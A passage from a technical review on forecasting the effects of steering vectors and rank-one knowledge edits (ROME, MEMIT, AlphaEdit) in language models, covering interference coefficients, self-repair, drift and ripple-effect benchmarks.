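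Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% of the range of true effects for comparing numbers in Gemma 2 2B to 69% for completing facts in Pythia 410M. On factual completion, the error was at least 42% in all five models tested. The estimates were better at ranking components than at giving the sizes of their effects. On facts in Gemma 2 2B, the error was 52%, but estimated and true rankings agreed at 0.72 on Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 like Spearman's. The test replaced one word of each factual prompt with a random token, which is a cruder change than most steering, so these percentages don't apply directly to steering vectors.

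They also propose a score to compute before any edit, which divides the curvature term by the forecast. For a steering vector it is

R = α|vᵀHv| / (2|∇f·v|)

In the earlier example, with a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of −0.1, R is 0.1α, so a limit of 0.3 allows strengths up to 3. On Pythia 410M, this limit flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad, so a high score mostly meant that the estimate needed checking. A low score was fairly reassuring, since these figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were off by more than half, compared with 16% of all estimates.

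A forecaster cannot use the curvature of the edited neuron alone in place of the whole network's curvature along v. Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Computing the network's curvature takes one forward and two backward passes for each vector and prompt. That is more computation than a single edited run, but one calculation covers every edit strength.

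Adding the curvature term to the forecast usually reduced the error. On the number task in Gemma 2 2B, the error fell from 7.4% to 0.6%. But on a task in which Pythia 410M chose between two names, the change in activation was so large that the curvature term raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each step reduced the error to 18%. On factual completion, even the five-step version left errors of 32% to 64%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that curvature is the main source of error.

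For the saturated attention weight, R is about 4, far above the limit, and the forecast of 0.02 is indeed far from the true value of 0.88. Adding the curvature term only raises the forecast to 0.10, so a high R is a better reason to measure the effect than to correct the forecast.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. They measured a small sample of components exactly, added the sample's median error to the estimates for the rest, and used the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. Across three models of up to 32 billion parameters and three tasks, this left 11% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to include components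 with small estimates, because taking the correction from only the largest estimates raised the error in eight of the nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were riskier. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% for one model on the name task.

### Stable regions

In some places the output hardly responds to a small change, then switches abruptly as the change grows. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts, recorded the activation at the last token after the first layer, and moved in 50 steps from one prompt's activation to the other's. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed nearly constant near each end and jumped somewhere in between. For prompts that differed only in a similar last word, such as "mist" and "dust", a small Qwen model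 responded almost in proportion. Untrained models also responded almost in proportion, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. The pattern also appeared in several other model families, although Gemma was an exception.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the flat stretches in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. The stretches remained when they held the attention outputs fixed but disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed. Each additional layer between the edit and the measurement made the stretches flatter and the jump steeper. First-order forecasts should therefore work better for edits close to the output, though those edits have fewer layers in which to act.

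How far an activation can move before the jump depends on the direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early-layer activations in six models and recorded the angle at which the output passed a threshold. A smaller rotation was enough when it was towards a concept, such as gender or wealth, than when it was towards a mixture of two concepts. The difference is small. Their fitted exponent of about 2.3 implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger than either direction alone. Differences between single directions can be much greater, up to a factor of about 70 on one measure of the output. A tolerance measured by adding random noise is therefore of little use for predicting the tolerance to a steering vector.

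A forecast made inside a stable region predicts almost no effect at any strength. Before editing, the warning sign is a slope close to zero along a vector that should matter. R may then be large only because the forecast in its denominator is small. Computing the slope at several points along the planned path, h + αv for increasing α, and looking for a spike is more informative. This requires running later layers on shifted activations, so it is no longer a pure forecast, but it doesn't require generating text.

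Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) use a version of this check to choose steering strengths in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. On their account, later layers move activations back towards the regions that natural text occupies, and steering works by moving an activation from one region to another. To steer Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, they set the strength for each token to reach the next point along the steering direction where the output of four layers changes most slowly. On web text outside the tuning data, this reduced the share of next tokens that were not Chinese to 6.6%, from 8.2% with the best fixed strength. The best possible strength for each token would have given 3.9%, so the location of the regions explains only part of what makes a strength good.

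### Layers that counteract the edit

Later layers can also counteract a change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time and found that another attention layer compensated. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the probability of the leading token, also adjusted. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this self-repair, though incomplete, in models of many sizes and families. When a vector was added to the activations in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the part of the activation change that lay along that vector shrank exponentially over later layers. If each layer removed 10% of it, about 12% would remain after 20 layers.

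Whether this spoils a forecast depends on its form. If later layers counteract a change in proportion to its size, the full gradient already includes their response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested for proportionality in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict, and varied the true-or-false signal in those neurons from its normal value, λ = 1, through zero to its reverse, λ = −1. They then measured how much other neurons and directions further on contributed to the verdict:

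contribution = c + γλ

Of 81 such directions, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero. For 52 of them γ was negative, so they opposed the signal in the unedited model and opposed it less as it weakened. This drop in existing opposition can look like a repair that starts after the damage. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond full reversal, so the linear fit may not hold for strong steering.

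A forecast that only multiplies v by the unembedding matrix ignores every layer in between, so it misses any opposition from them. Comparing it with the full gradient before editing shows how much opposition to expect. If the direct path gives 2 logits per unit of strength and the full gradient gives 0.8, the later layers cancel 1.2. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to compute the cosine between what the edited neuron writes and what each later direction reads. The ranking by cosine correlated with the ranking by size of γ, with Spearman correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The cosine does not give the sign of γ, so it shows which later parts will respond strongly but not whether they will help or oppose the edit.

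Some backups may start to matter only after a component is removed, and the gradient at the unedited model would not reveal them. To find them, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the component and then looks for others whose importance has grown. Removing a component is a large change, so a forecaster should trust the gradient less for a removal than for a small adjustment.

### Drift over generated text

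The forecasts so far cover one token, given a fixed text. When a model writes a long answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so once the edit changes one token, the text differs from the unedited answer on which the slopes were computed. If an edit had a 2% chance of changing each token, the first 50 tokens would all be unchanged in 36% of cases, and the first 200 in 2%.

Rounding errors alone can cause this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems under different computing set-ups, always taking the most probable token. Over 90% of the answers diverged at some point with a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% for a 32-bit format. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two 16-bit formats on six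 models and three benchmarks, and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs. Most steering vectors change the activations far more than rounding does.

Such switches happen where two tokens have nearly equal logits, so a forecaster can estimate where the text will first change by comparing, at each position of the unedited answer, the gap between the top two tokens with the forecast shift in that gap. If the runner-up is 0.3 logits behind and gains 0.1 on the leader per unit of edit strength, a strength of 4 puts it ahead. The forecast applies to the text the edited model will write only up to the first switch, because later positions were computed on the unedited answer. But two answers can differ in wording and still reach the same conclusion, so the average level of a behaviour may remain predictable after the exact words no longer are.

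Drift could also come from the edited activations themselves, which the model stores and reuses when it computes later tokens. *VERS* (2026) separated this from the effect of changed words by running a reasoning model over the same 789 answers (1.93 million tokens) with and without steering. The stored edits had very little effect at later tokens. The steering effect also did not fade over long answers. But *VERS* steered only at paragraph breaks, about 3% to 5% of tokens, and an edit at every position stores far more altered activations. One can check for this drift before generating anything by running an existing answer through the model with and without the edit and seeing whether the differences grow towards the end.

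## Calculating how a rank-one weight edit affects other inputs

Most forecasts are approximate because of how later layers respond to an edit. But a forecaster can calculate exactly how much a weight edit changes the edited matrix's output for any other input. With ROME, this requires the key of the edited fact, the key of each fact to be checked, and a matrix of statistics that the editing code already uses.

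### The problem ROME solves

Let the columns of K be the keys stored in an MLP's output matrix W, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W fits these pairs as well as any matrix can in the least-squares sense, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. To give a key k_e the new value v_e (k* and v* in the earlier description of ROME), they look for the matrix Ŵ that

minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk_e = v_e

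The constraint adds one term to the least-squares condition, which becomes ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lk_eᵀ for some vector L. Subtracting the condition for W and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Lk_eᵀ. The edited matrix is therefore

Ŵ = W + L(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k_e and setting the result equal to v_e gives

L = (v_e − Wk_e) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

Nobody can list every key a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. C is large in directions where ordinary keys vary a lot. The edit uses the inverse of C, so it depends less on those directions, where a change would disturb many stored pairs.

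### The interference coefficient

Multiplying the edited matrix by some other key k_j gives the change in that key's value:

Ŵk_j − Wk_j = p(k_e, k_j) × (v_e − Wk_e)

p(k_e, k_j) = (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_j) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

The vector v_e − Wk_e, the gap between the new value and the old one, is u in the earlier description of a rank-one edit, and p is a·k. The formula uses only the matrix that ROME adds, so it holds even if W is not a good least-squares fit. But the forecaster has to use the same estimate of C as the editing code.

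Suppose C is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and the edited key is k_e = (2, 1). Then C⁻¹k_e = (0.5, 1) and k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e = 2, so a key (x, y) has p = 0.25x + 0.5y.

| Key | Cosine with k_e | p |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.447 | 0.5 |

The edit leaves the value of (2, −1) unchanged and moves the value of (0, 1) by half the gap, even though (2, −1) has the higher cosine with the edited key. The cosine is misleading because it gives full weight to the first coordinate, which is large in most keys and so does little to identify which fact a key belongs to. A forecast based on ordinary cosines between activations, such as Baser and colleagues' score, can therefore disagree with p.

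*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes p as a dot product in whitened space, where keys have been multiplied by C^(−1/2) to give them equal variance in every direction. In the example, whitening makes k_e and (2, −1) perpendicular by turning them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and it leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

The coefficient also depends on which of the two facts is edited. Editing (2, 1) moves the value of (0, 1) by half the gap, but editing (0, 1) moves the value of (2, 1) by the whole gap, because the denominator is then 1 instead of 2. A table of coefficients therefore needs two entries for each pair of facts, one for each direction.

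The mean of p² over the sampled keys summarises how much an edit disturbs ordinary text. Defining C as an average over those keys instead of a sum leaves every p the same and makes this mean exactly 1/(k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e). The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over the sample equals the number of dimensions, 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, so an edit to a typical key in that model has a root-mean-square p of 1/√6400, or about 0.0125. Editing a key with a much smaller k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e will disturb other text more, and a forecaster can see this before choosing the new value. But the mean of p² can be small even when p is large for a few related facts.

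### Several edits

MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once, replaces ROME's strict constraint with a compromise between new and stored pairs. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, write its change to the matrix as

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λC)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are their gaps, and λ sets how much weight the stored pairs get. For a single fact, this equals ROME's change multiplied by s/(s + λ), with s = k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e. In the example s is 2, so λ = 1 gives two-thirds of the ROME edit at every key. The two methods then rank other facts identically, at least in the first layer that MEMIT edits.

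With more than one edit, the coefficients interact. Suppose values are single numbers and an editor wants to raise the values at keys (2, 1) and (0, 1) by 1 each. The table shows the total change at each key if the editor uses ROME twice, and if the editor inserts both facts together with λ close to 0.

| Key | After editing (2, 1) | After also editing (0, 1) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
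| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The first ROME edit already raises the value of (0, 1) by 0.5, so the second only has to add the other 0.5. But it adds the same amount at (2, 1), which ends up 50% too high. Inserting both facts together avoids this, at the price of a larger change at (2, −1). The forecast for a batch therefore has to come from the batch formula. For a sequence of ROME edits, Hu and colleagues derive the total shift at k_j as

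Σ p(kᵢ, k_j) × (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ)

where Wᵢ₋₁ is the matrix just before edit i. Each coefficient can be computed at the start, but the gaps depend on the earlier edits.

An editor can reduce the damage to earlier edits by adding their keys to the bracket in MEMIT's formula. Liu and colleagues call this history-aware editing. In the example with λ = 1, editing (0, 1) normally moves the value of (2, 1) as much as the value of (0, 1). When the formula includes the earlier key, the edit moves the value of (2, 1) only half as much.

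Hu and colleagues conclude that interference grows linearly with the number of edits until the model fails. This is the worst case, in which all the shifts at a given key have the same direction. Suppose that every coefficient has a size of 0.01 and every gap has the same length. In the worst case, 100 edits add up to one full gap. If the shifts have random directions, they partly cancel and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so it takes about 10,000 edits to reach one full gap. Hu and colleagues note that sequences of ROME or MEMIT edits make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of steps. That is much sooner than random cancellation would suggest. Shared directions, a few large coefficients or gaps that grow as the matrix changes could each explain the difference.

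### How large the coefficients are in real models

To measure the coefficients, Hu and colleagues took 128 facts that all their models completed correctly, recorded the key at the last token of each subject, and computed p for every pair. They did this in every layer of eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. No layer of any model kept all the facts separate. The coefficients were centred on zero with a sharp peak and long tails, so most pairs of facts hardly affect each other and a few affect each other strongly.

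Hu and colleagues summarise each distribution by its kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the centre and a few lie far out. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. It was higher in early layers than in late ones, and lower in Llama 2 than in much smaller models of the other two families. Halving every coefficient would reduce interference but leave the kurtosis unchanged, so high kurtosis doesn't necessarily mean low interference, as Hu and colleagues take it to. The largest coefficients are easier to interpret. In the first layer, the 20th largest coefficient was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in Medium, 0.35 in Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. Larger models therefore seem to have fewer strongly overlapping pairs, at least in that layer.

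In GPT-J's first layer, 14 coefficients were 1.00 and the next largest was 0.13. The pairs at 1.00 included the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats these subjects alike because they are closely related. A simpler explanation is that the two names in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP side by side, so its first MLP receives only the embedding of the current token, and two names with the same last token must have the same key. GPT-2 runs attention first, and its coefficient between the two operating systems was below 1 (0.94 or 0.82 in GPT-2 Small, depending on which one is edited).

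An edit to Mayakovsky's native language in GPT-J's first layer would thus add exactly the same vector for Bukovsky. Editors usually work a few layers later, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name. A forecaster should compute p at the layer to be edited, since a coefficient from another layer may be very inaccurate. It also makes sense to check facts about subjects whose names end the same way, even if they have nothing else in common.

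### Facts that share a subject or a relation

Real models store an uncontrolled mixture of facts, so it is hard to tell which kinds of fact an edit damages. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, therefore trained small models only on invented facts. Each fact linked two of 200 entities by one of 50 relations, and every entity and relation had five interchangeable names. They made two sets of facts, a uniform graph in which any two entities were equally likely to be linked, and an uneven graph in which a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real knowledge. Models with 6, 12 and 24 layers learned at least 99% of the facts.

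The researchers then used ROME to change the object of one fact. They tested the edit on two groups of facts, one sharing the edited fact's subject and the other sharing its relation. For each group, they measured the update magnitude, which is the length of the vector the edit adds, and how often the model kept its original answer.

| Graph and layers | Update magnitude, same subject | Update magnitude, same relation | Answers kept, same subject | Answers kept, same relation |
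|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 | 19.2 | 3.8 | 57% | 100% |
| Uniform, 12 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 40% | 100% |
| Uniform, 24 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 36% | 99% |
| Uneven, 6 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 48% | 100% |
| Uneven, 12 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 25% | 100% |
| Uneven, 24 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 17% | 100% |

The formula for p explains why an edit is so likely to affect other facts about the same subject. In these models the subject is the first token, and a model that processes text from left to right computes the subject's key before it reaches the relation. All facts that use the same name for the subject therefore have the same key at that token, so p is 1 for each of them. The same is true of ordinary sentences that begin with the subject. An edit adds exactly the same vector at the end of the name in "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was built in". Whether the second answer changes depends on how the later layers process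 that vector.

Takahashi and colleagues also found that, in the uneven graph, the number of links a subject had correlated strongly with the overall loss of accuracy after editing it, with Spearman correlations of 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 for the three model sizes. In the uniform graph, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33. Much of the strong correlation in the uneven graph may be simple arithmetic. If an edit breaks a fixed share of the facts about its subject, a subject with ten times as many facts loses ten times as many. The number of known facts about a subject is still a useful predictor, and it takes very little compute.

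A second predictor was edit intensity, the distance the edit moves the subject's vector. The edit acts in the first layer here, so this distance is the length of the gap, which an editor knows once the search for v_e finishes. Edit intensity correlated with damage at 0.64 and 0.71 in the two smaller models of the uneven graph and at about 0.3 in the uniform graph. In the 24-layer model of the uneven graph, the correlation was −0.05 and not statistically significant, so this predictor may not work in deep models.

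Among facts about the edited subject, the ones the edit broke had relations more similar to the edited relation than the ones it left intact. This held in all six models, although the differences were modest (in the 6-layer uniform model, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for broken facts and 0.49 for intact ones). The broken facts also tended to have objects in more crowded parts of the model's vector space, but most of these differences were tiny, and one model showed the opposite. A forecaster can compute both measures before the edit. The evidence comes from three-token sentences and a single editing method, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for a large model.

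### Null-space edits

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, aim to make interference zero by design. They collect keys K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and look for the null space, the set of directions that none of these keys contains. A projection matrix P removes everything from a vector except its part in the null space, so PK₀ = 0. If an edit has the form ΔP, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

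and the matrix returns the old value for every key in K₀, no matter how large the edit is. For a first edit of a single fact, their solution gives the interference coefficient

p = (k_eᵀPk_j) / (k_eᵀPk_e + β)

where β is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the keys to be preserved fill the first two of three dimensions, for example, P keeps only the third. An editor can then change the value of (2, 1, 3) without affecting any key that has a zero in third place. But the value of (2, 1, 0) can't be changed at all.

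In tests with 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. It also did less damage to neighbouring facts, which share the relation and the original answer but have a different subject. The share of neighbouring prompts with the correct result fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's drop of more than 20 points is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of no interference, perhaps partly because the guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which may not include a neighbour's key.

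The guarantee also fails for the sampled keys. Liu and colleagues point out that K₀K₀ᵀ is normally full-rank, meaning that the keys have some component in every direction. This is expected when 100,000 keys share a space of several thousand dimensions. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, so an edit restricted to it would change nothing. Each eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is the total squared size of the keys along one direction, and AlphaEdit treats very small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01. The keys still have small components in the directions below this cut-off, so each edit slightly changes the layer's outputs for the preserved keys.

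Liu and colleagues measured this leakage as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, the total change in the preserved values, over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. It grew throughout, and AlphaEdit often leaked more than MEMIT, which does not guarantee zero interference but does penalise changes to stored pairs. With their cut-off of 0.02, leakage is at most √0.02, or about 0.14, times the size of the accumulated weight change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so leakage can keep growing only if the weight change does.

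A null-space edit can require a large weight change. If only a tenth of a key's length lies in the permitted directions, the row that the edit adds must be ten times as long as it would be without the restriction. An editor can compute this fraction, ‖Pk_e‖/‖k_e‖, for each planned edit and treat a low value as a warning.

Liu and colleagues propose BetaEdit, which restores the penalty on stored pairs and recomputes the null space every 1,000 edits so that it also protects earlier edits. After 5,000 edits made one at a time to Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit produced the new answer in 89.0% of cases. The history-aware version of MEMIT did so in 87.1% and AlphaEdit in 0%. In this test, a penalty protected the model better than AlphaEdit's projection, which was supposed to make the penalty unnecessary. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit still reached 95.9% after 5,000 edits, so the number of edits a method can sustain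 depends on the model.

How many edits are safe also depends on the test. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the original results at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, made in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 48% to 49% of cases in all four models tested, including GPT-J. At 10,000 edits GPT-J was back at 98%, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether this was a real recovery or an error in the evaluation. These results don't establish a safe number of edits to plan around. Measuring the leakage on a fixed set of keys after each batch is more reliable, and it only needs a matrix multiplication.

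The guarantee can also break when several people edit copies of the same model and merge the results. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL between ten editors. Each editor's change stayed within the null space almost perfectly. They then combined the changes with an existing method that multiplies each one by a weighting matrix M:

merged change = Σ ΔᵢMᵢ

Multiplying by M mixes the permitted directions with the protected ones. The part of the merged change outside the null space had up to 14% of the length of the whole change. Edit success was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when all the edits were made in one place, and accuracy on neighbouring facts was 60.2%, compared with 64.4%. A plain average of the changes would have stayed within the null space, because multiplying by a single number does not mix directions. A forecast for merged edits should therefore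 apply the calculation to the final weight change, not to each editor's contribution.

### From the matrix to the output

The equation for p gives the exact shift at the edited matrix but not the change in the model's answer, and experiments by Takahashi and colleagues show how different the two can be. In the 24-layer model of the uneven graph, the average update for facts with the same relation was 80% as large as for facts with the same subject. But the model kept nearly all of its answers for the same-relation facts and only 17% for the same-subject facts. Ranking the groups by update size would have put them in the right order but would not have predicted such a large difference.

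Part of the difference comes from how strongly later layers amplify the shift. Takahashi and colleagues divided the movement of the final vector by the movement of the subject's vector after the first layer. In the 24-layer uniform model, this ratio averaged 4.3 for facts that the edit broke and 3.5 for facts that survived. They needed the edited model to compute it, so it is an explanation and not a forecast. A forecaster can use the gradient of the unedited model in its place. The edited matrix acts at every token t of a prompt, so the first-order forecast for an output f is

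change in f ≈ Σ p(k_e, k_t) × (∇ₜf · (v_e − Wk_e))

Suppose only two tokens matter, with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.1, and the full gap would add 2 logits at the first and 5 at the second. The forecast is (0.5 × 2) + (−0.1 × 5) = 0.5 logits.

Some models apply a non-linear step immediately after the matrix. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the vector added to the stream differs from the one the formula gives. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this is why AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable in only 45% of cases in the 2-billion-parameter version. Normalisation can explain why an edit misses its target, but not damage to preserved keys, because an unchanged value stays unchanged after normalisation. Accuracy on neighbouring facts in that model also fell from 86% to 55%, so something else must also have gone wrong.

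The exact calculation also relies on the model processing text from left to right. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edited models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. In such a model every token can influence every other, so the subject's key may change each time the model fills a blank, and a key from one run is valid only for that step. Edits with one-token answers worked about as well as in left-to-right models, but longer answers failed much more often because the editor had chosen the new value for a fully blank answer. Including partly filled answers in the search for the new value restored much of the performance.

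### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

The editor must choose a layer before applying the formula. Meng and colleagues based their choice on causal tracing, in which they restored single internal states of a model that had received a noisy subject. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layer where restoration helps most is also the best one to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they edited one layer at a time with ROME and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

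At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Across layers, the choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success. The tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total by only 0.1 percentage points. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation that tracing could account for, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor result at the last layer. This weakens the comparison, but Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, including the effect on paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

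They also tried tasks that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in edit success than the choice of layer alone. The largest gain came from an artificial task that used the same noisy subject as the tracing experiment. They attribute this to information about a subject building up over many layers, so that a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing shows where a fact is normally stored, while the success of an edit depends on where a new one can be written.

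Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations inside a model. They found an example where edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited location held the original behaviour.

Tracing still helps in choosing which token to edit. Both Meng and colleagues and Park and Jo found that editing works best at the last token of the subject, where tracing also finds a strong effect. The formula for p gives another reason to edit there. The last token of a prompt is often a common word such as "is", so different facts have similar keys at that position and each edit disturbs the others. When Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B at the last token of the prompt, success fell to 55% after 300 edits, compared with 97% when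 they edited at the last token of the subject.

A forecast based on gradients seems to work better than causal tracing for choosing which layer to edit. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited every layer in turn to find the best one for each fact, then compared those results with using one fixed layer for all facts in a dataset. In GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, the fixed layer was usually almost as good. The largest gaps they highlight were on a set of biographies, where the fixed layer reached 83% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Gemma, compared with 89% and 93% for the best layer for each fact. The layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 69% and 68%.

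Datta and colleagues find a good fixed layer without trial edits by computing gradients for the old and new answers on a sample of facts and combining them layer by layer. The layers chosen this way gave better edits than those chosen by tracing, and choosing them took less computation. The best layer differed between models but was fairly stable across datasets, so an editor can choose it once per model.

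*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) still supports localisation but argues that causal tracing finds the wrong components. In its account, some components look up a fact and add it to the residual stream, and others later extract it to produce the answer. Methods that search for large effects on the output mostly find the extracting components. In the paper's comparison, both causal tracing and attribution patching selected a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. Editing the extraction weights can change the answer to one question while leaving the fact available through another route, so the paper recommends editing the lookup components instead. This is compatible with the result of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit took effect but not whether it could be circumvented.

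The coefficient p measures interference directly, unlike these ways of choosing a layer. Someone with a list of facts to protect can run the unedited model once per fact, record the fact's key at each candidate layer, and compute p for the planned edit. If two layers are equally good for the edit, the one with smaller coefficients for the protected facts is the safer starting point.

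## Forecasting whether an edited fact carries its consequences with it

The interference coefficient measures how much an edit shifts another fact, but not whether that fact should change. In the earlier example, where Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship changes from American to Syrian, the currency of his country of citizenship should become the Syrian pound. This follows strictly from his new citizenship and Syria's currency. That his language should change to Arabic follows only by a rule of thumb, since people can change citizenship without learning a new language. A forecaster therefore needs a list of the facts that should change as well as an estimate of whether they will.

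### Six kinds of test

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) drew up such lists for thousands of edits. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six types of test. The table applies them to DiCaprio, whose mother is Irmelin Indenbirken.

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | What language does DiCaprio speak? | Arabic |
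| Compositionality I | What is the currency of DiCaprio's country of citizenship? | Syrian pound |
| Compositionality II | Of which country is Irmelin Indenbirken's son a citizen? | Syria |
| Subject aliasing | Of which country is Leonardo Wilhelm DiCaprio a citizen? | Syria |
| Preservation (if the edit adds a citizenship) | Which other citizenship does DiCaprio have? | American |
| Relation specificity | When was DiCaprio born? | 1974 |

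The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and hand-written rules for 54 relations supply the correct answers. Cohen and colleagues report 5,000 edits, but the subsets they list add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Some of the rules are also debatable. One derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, so giving the musician Prince a new sibling should change his mother. Yet the paper's example of relation specificity is that a new sibling should leave his mother unchanged.

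In the original tests, three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. These averages include only successful edits and questions the model could answer before the edit, so missing knowledge should not explain the low scores. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, stating the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" beat ROME by 29 points. The model could evidently infer many consequences from the prompt that it failed to infer after the weight edit.

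When an edited model gets a consequence wrong, it usually gives something other than its old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME in each of three models. The model gave its old answer in 20.5% to 27% of them and declined to answer, for example with "unknown", in 31% to 45%. In the rest it produced something wrong or unrelated. Forecasting that a model will not give the new answer, such as "Arabic", is therefore not enough to predict that it will keep the old one, such as "English".

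### Recent scores

Newer editing methods still often fail to carry an edited fact's consequences with it. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on Llama 3 8B with edits about popular subjects. The direct edit succeeded at least 98.8% of the time, but logical generalisation reached only 18.6% to 23.7%. Two of the methods were ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, so the weakness is not specific to rank-one edits.

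*RIPPLECOT* (2024) says that models do worst on two-hop questions (the two compositionality tests) and that performance falls further as the number of steps grows. But in Dong and colleagues' results, the four methods scored 33.2% to 41.7% on two-hop questions, well above their scores for logical generalisation. The ranking can also depend on the editing method. On GPT-2 XL, Cohen and colleagues found that ROME did better on two-hop questions than on logical generalisation, while MEND, which trains a separate network to produce the edits, did much worse on them.

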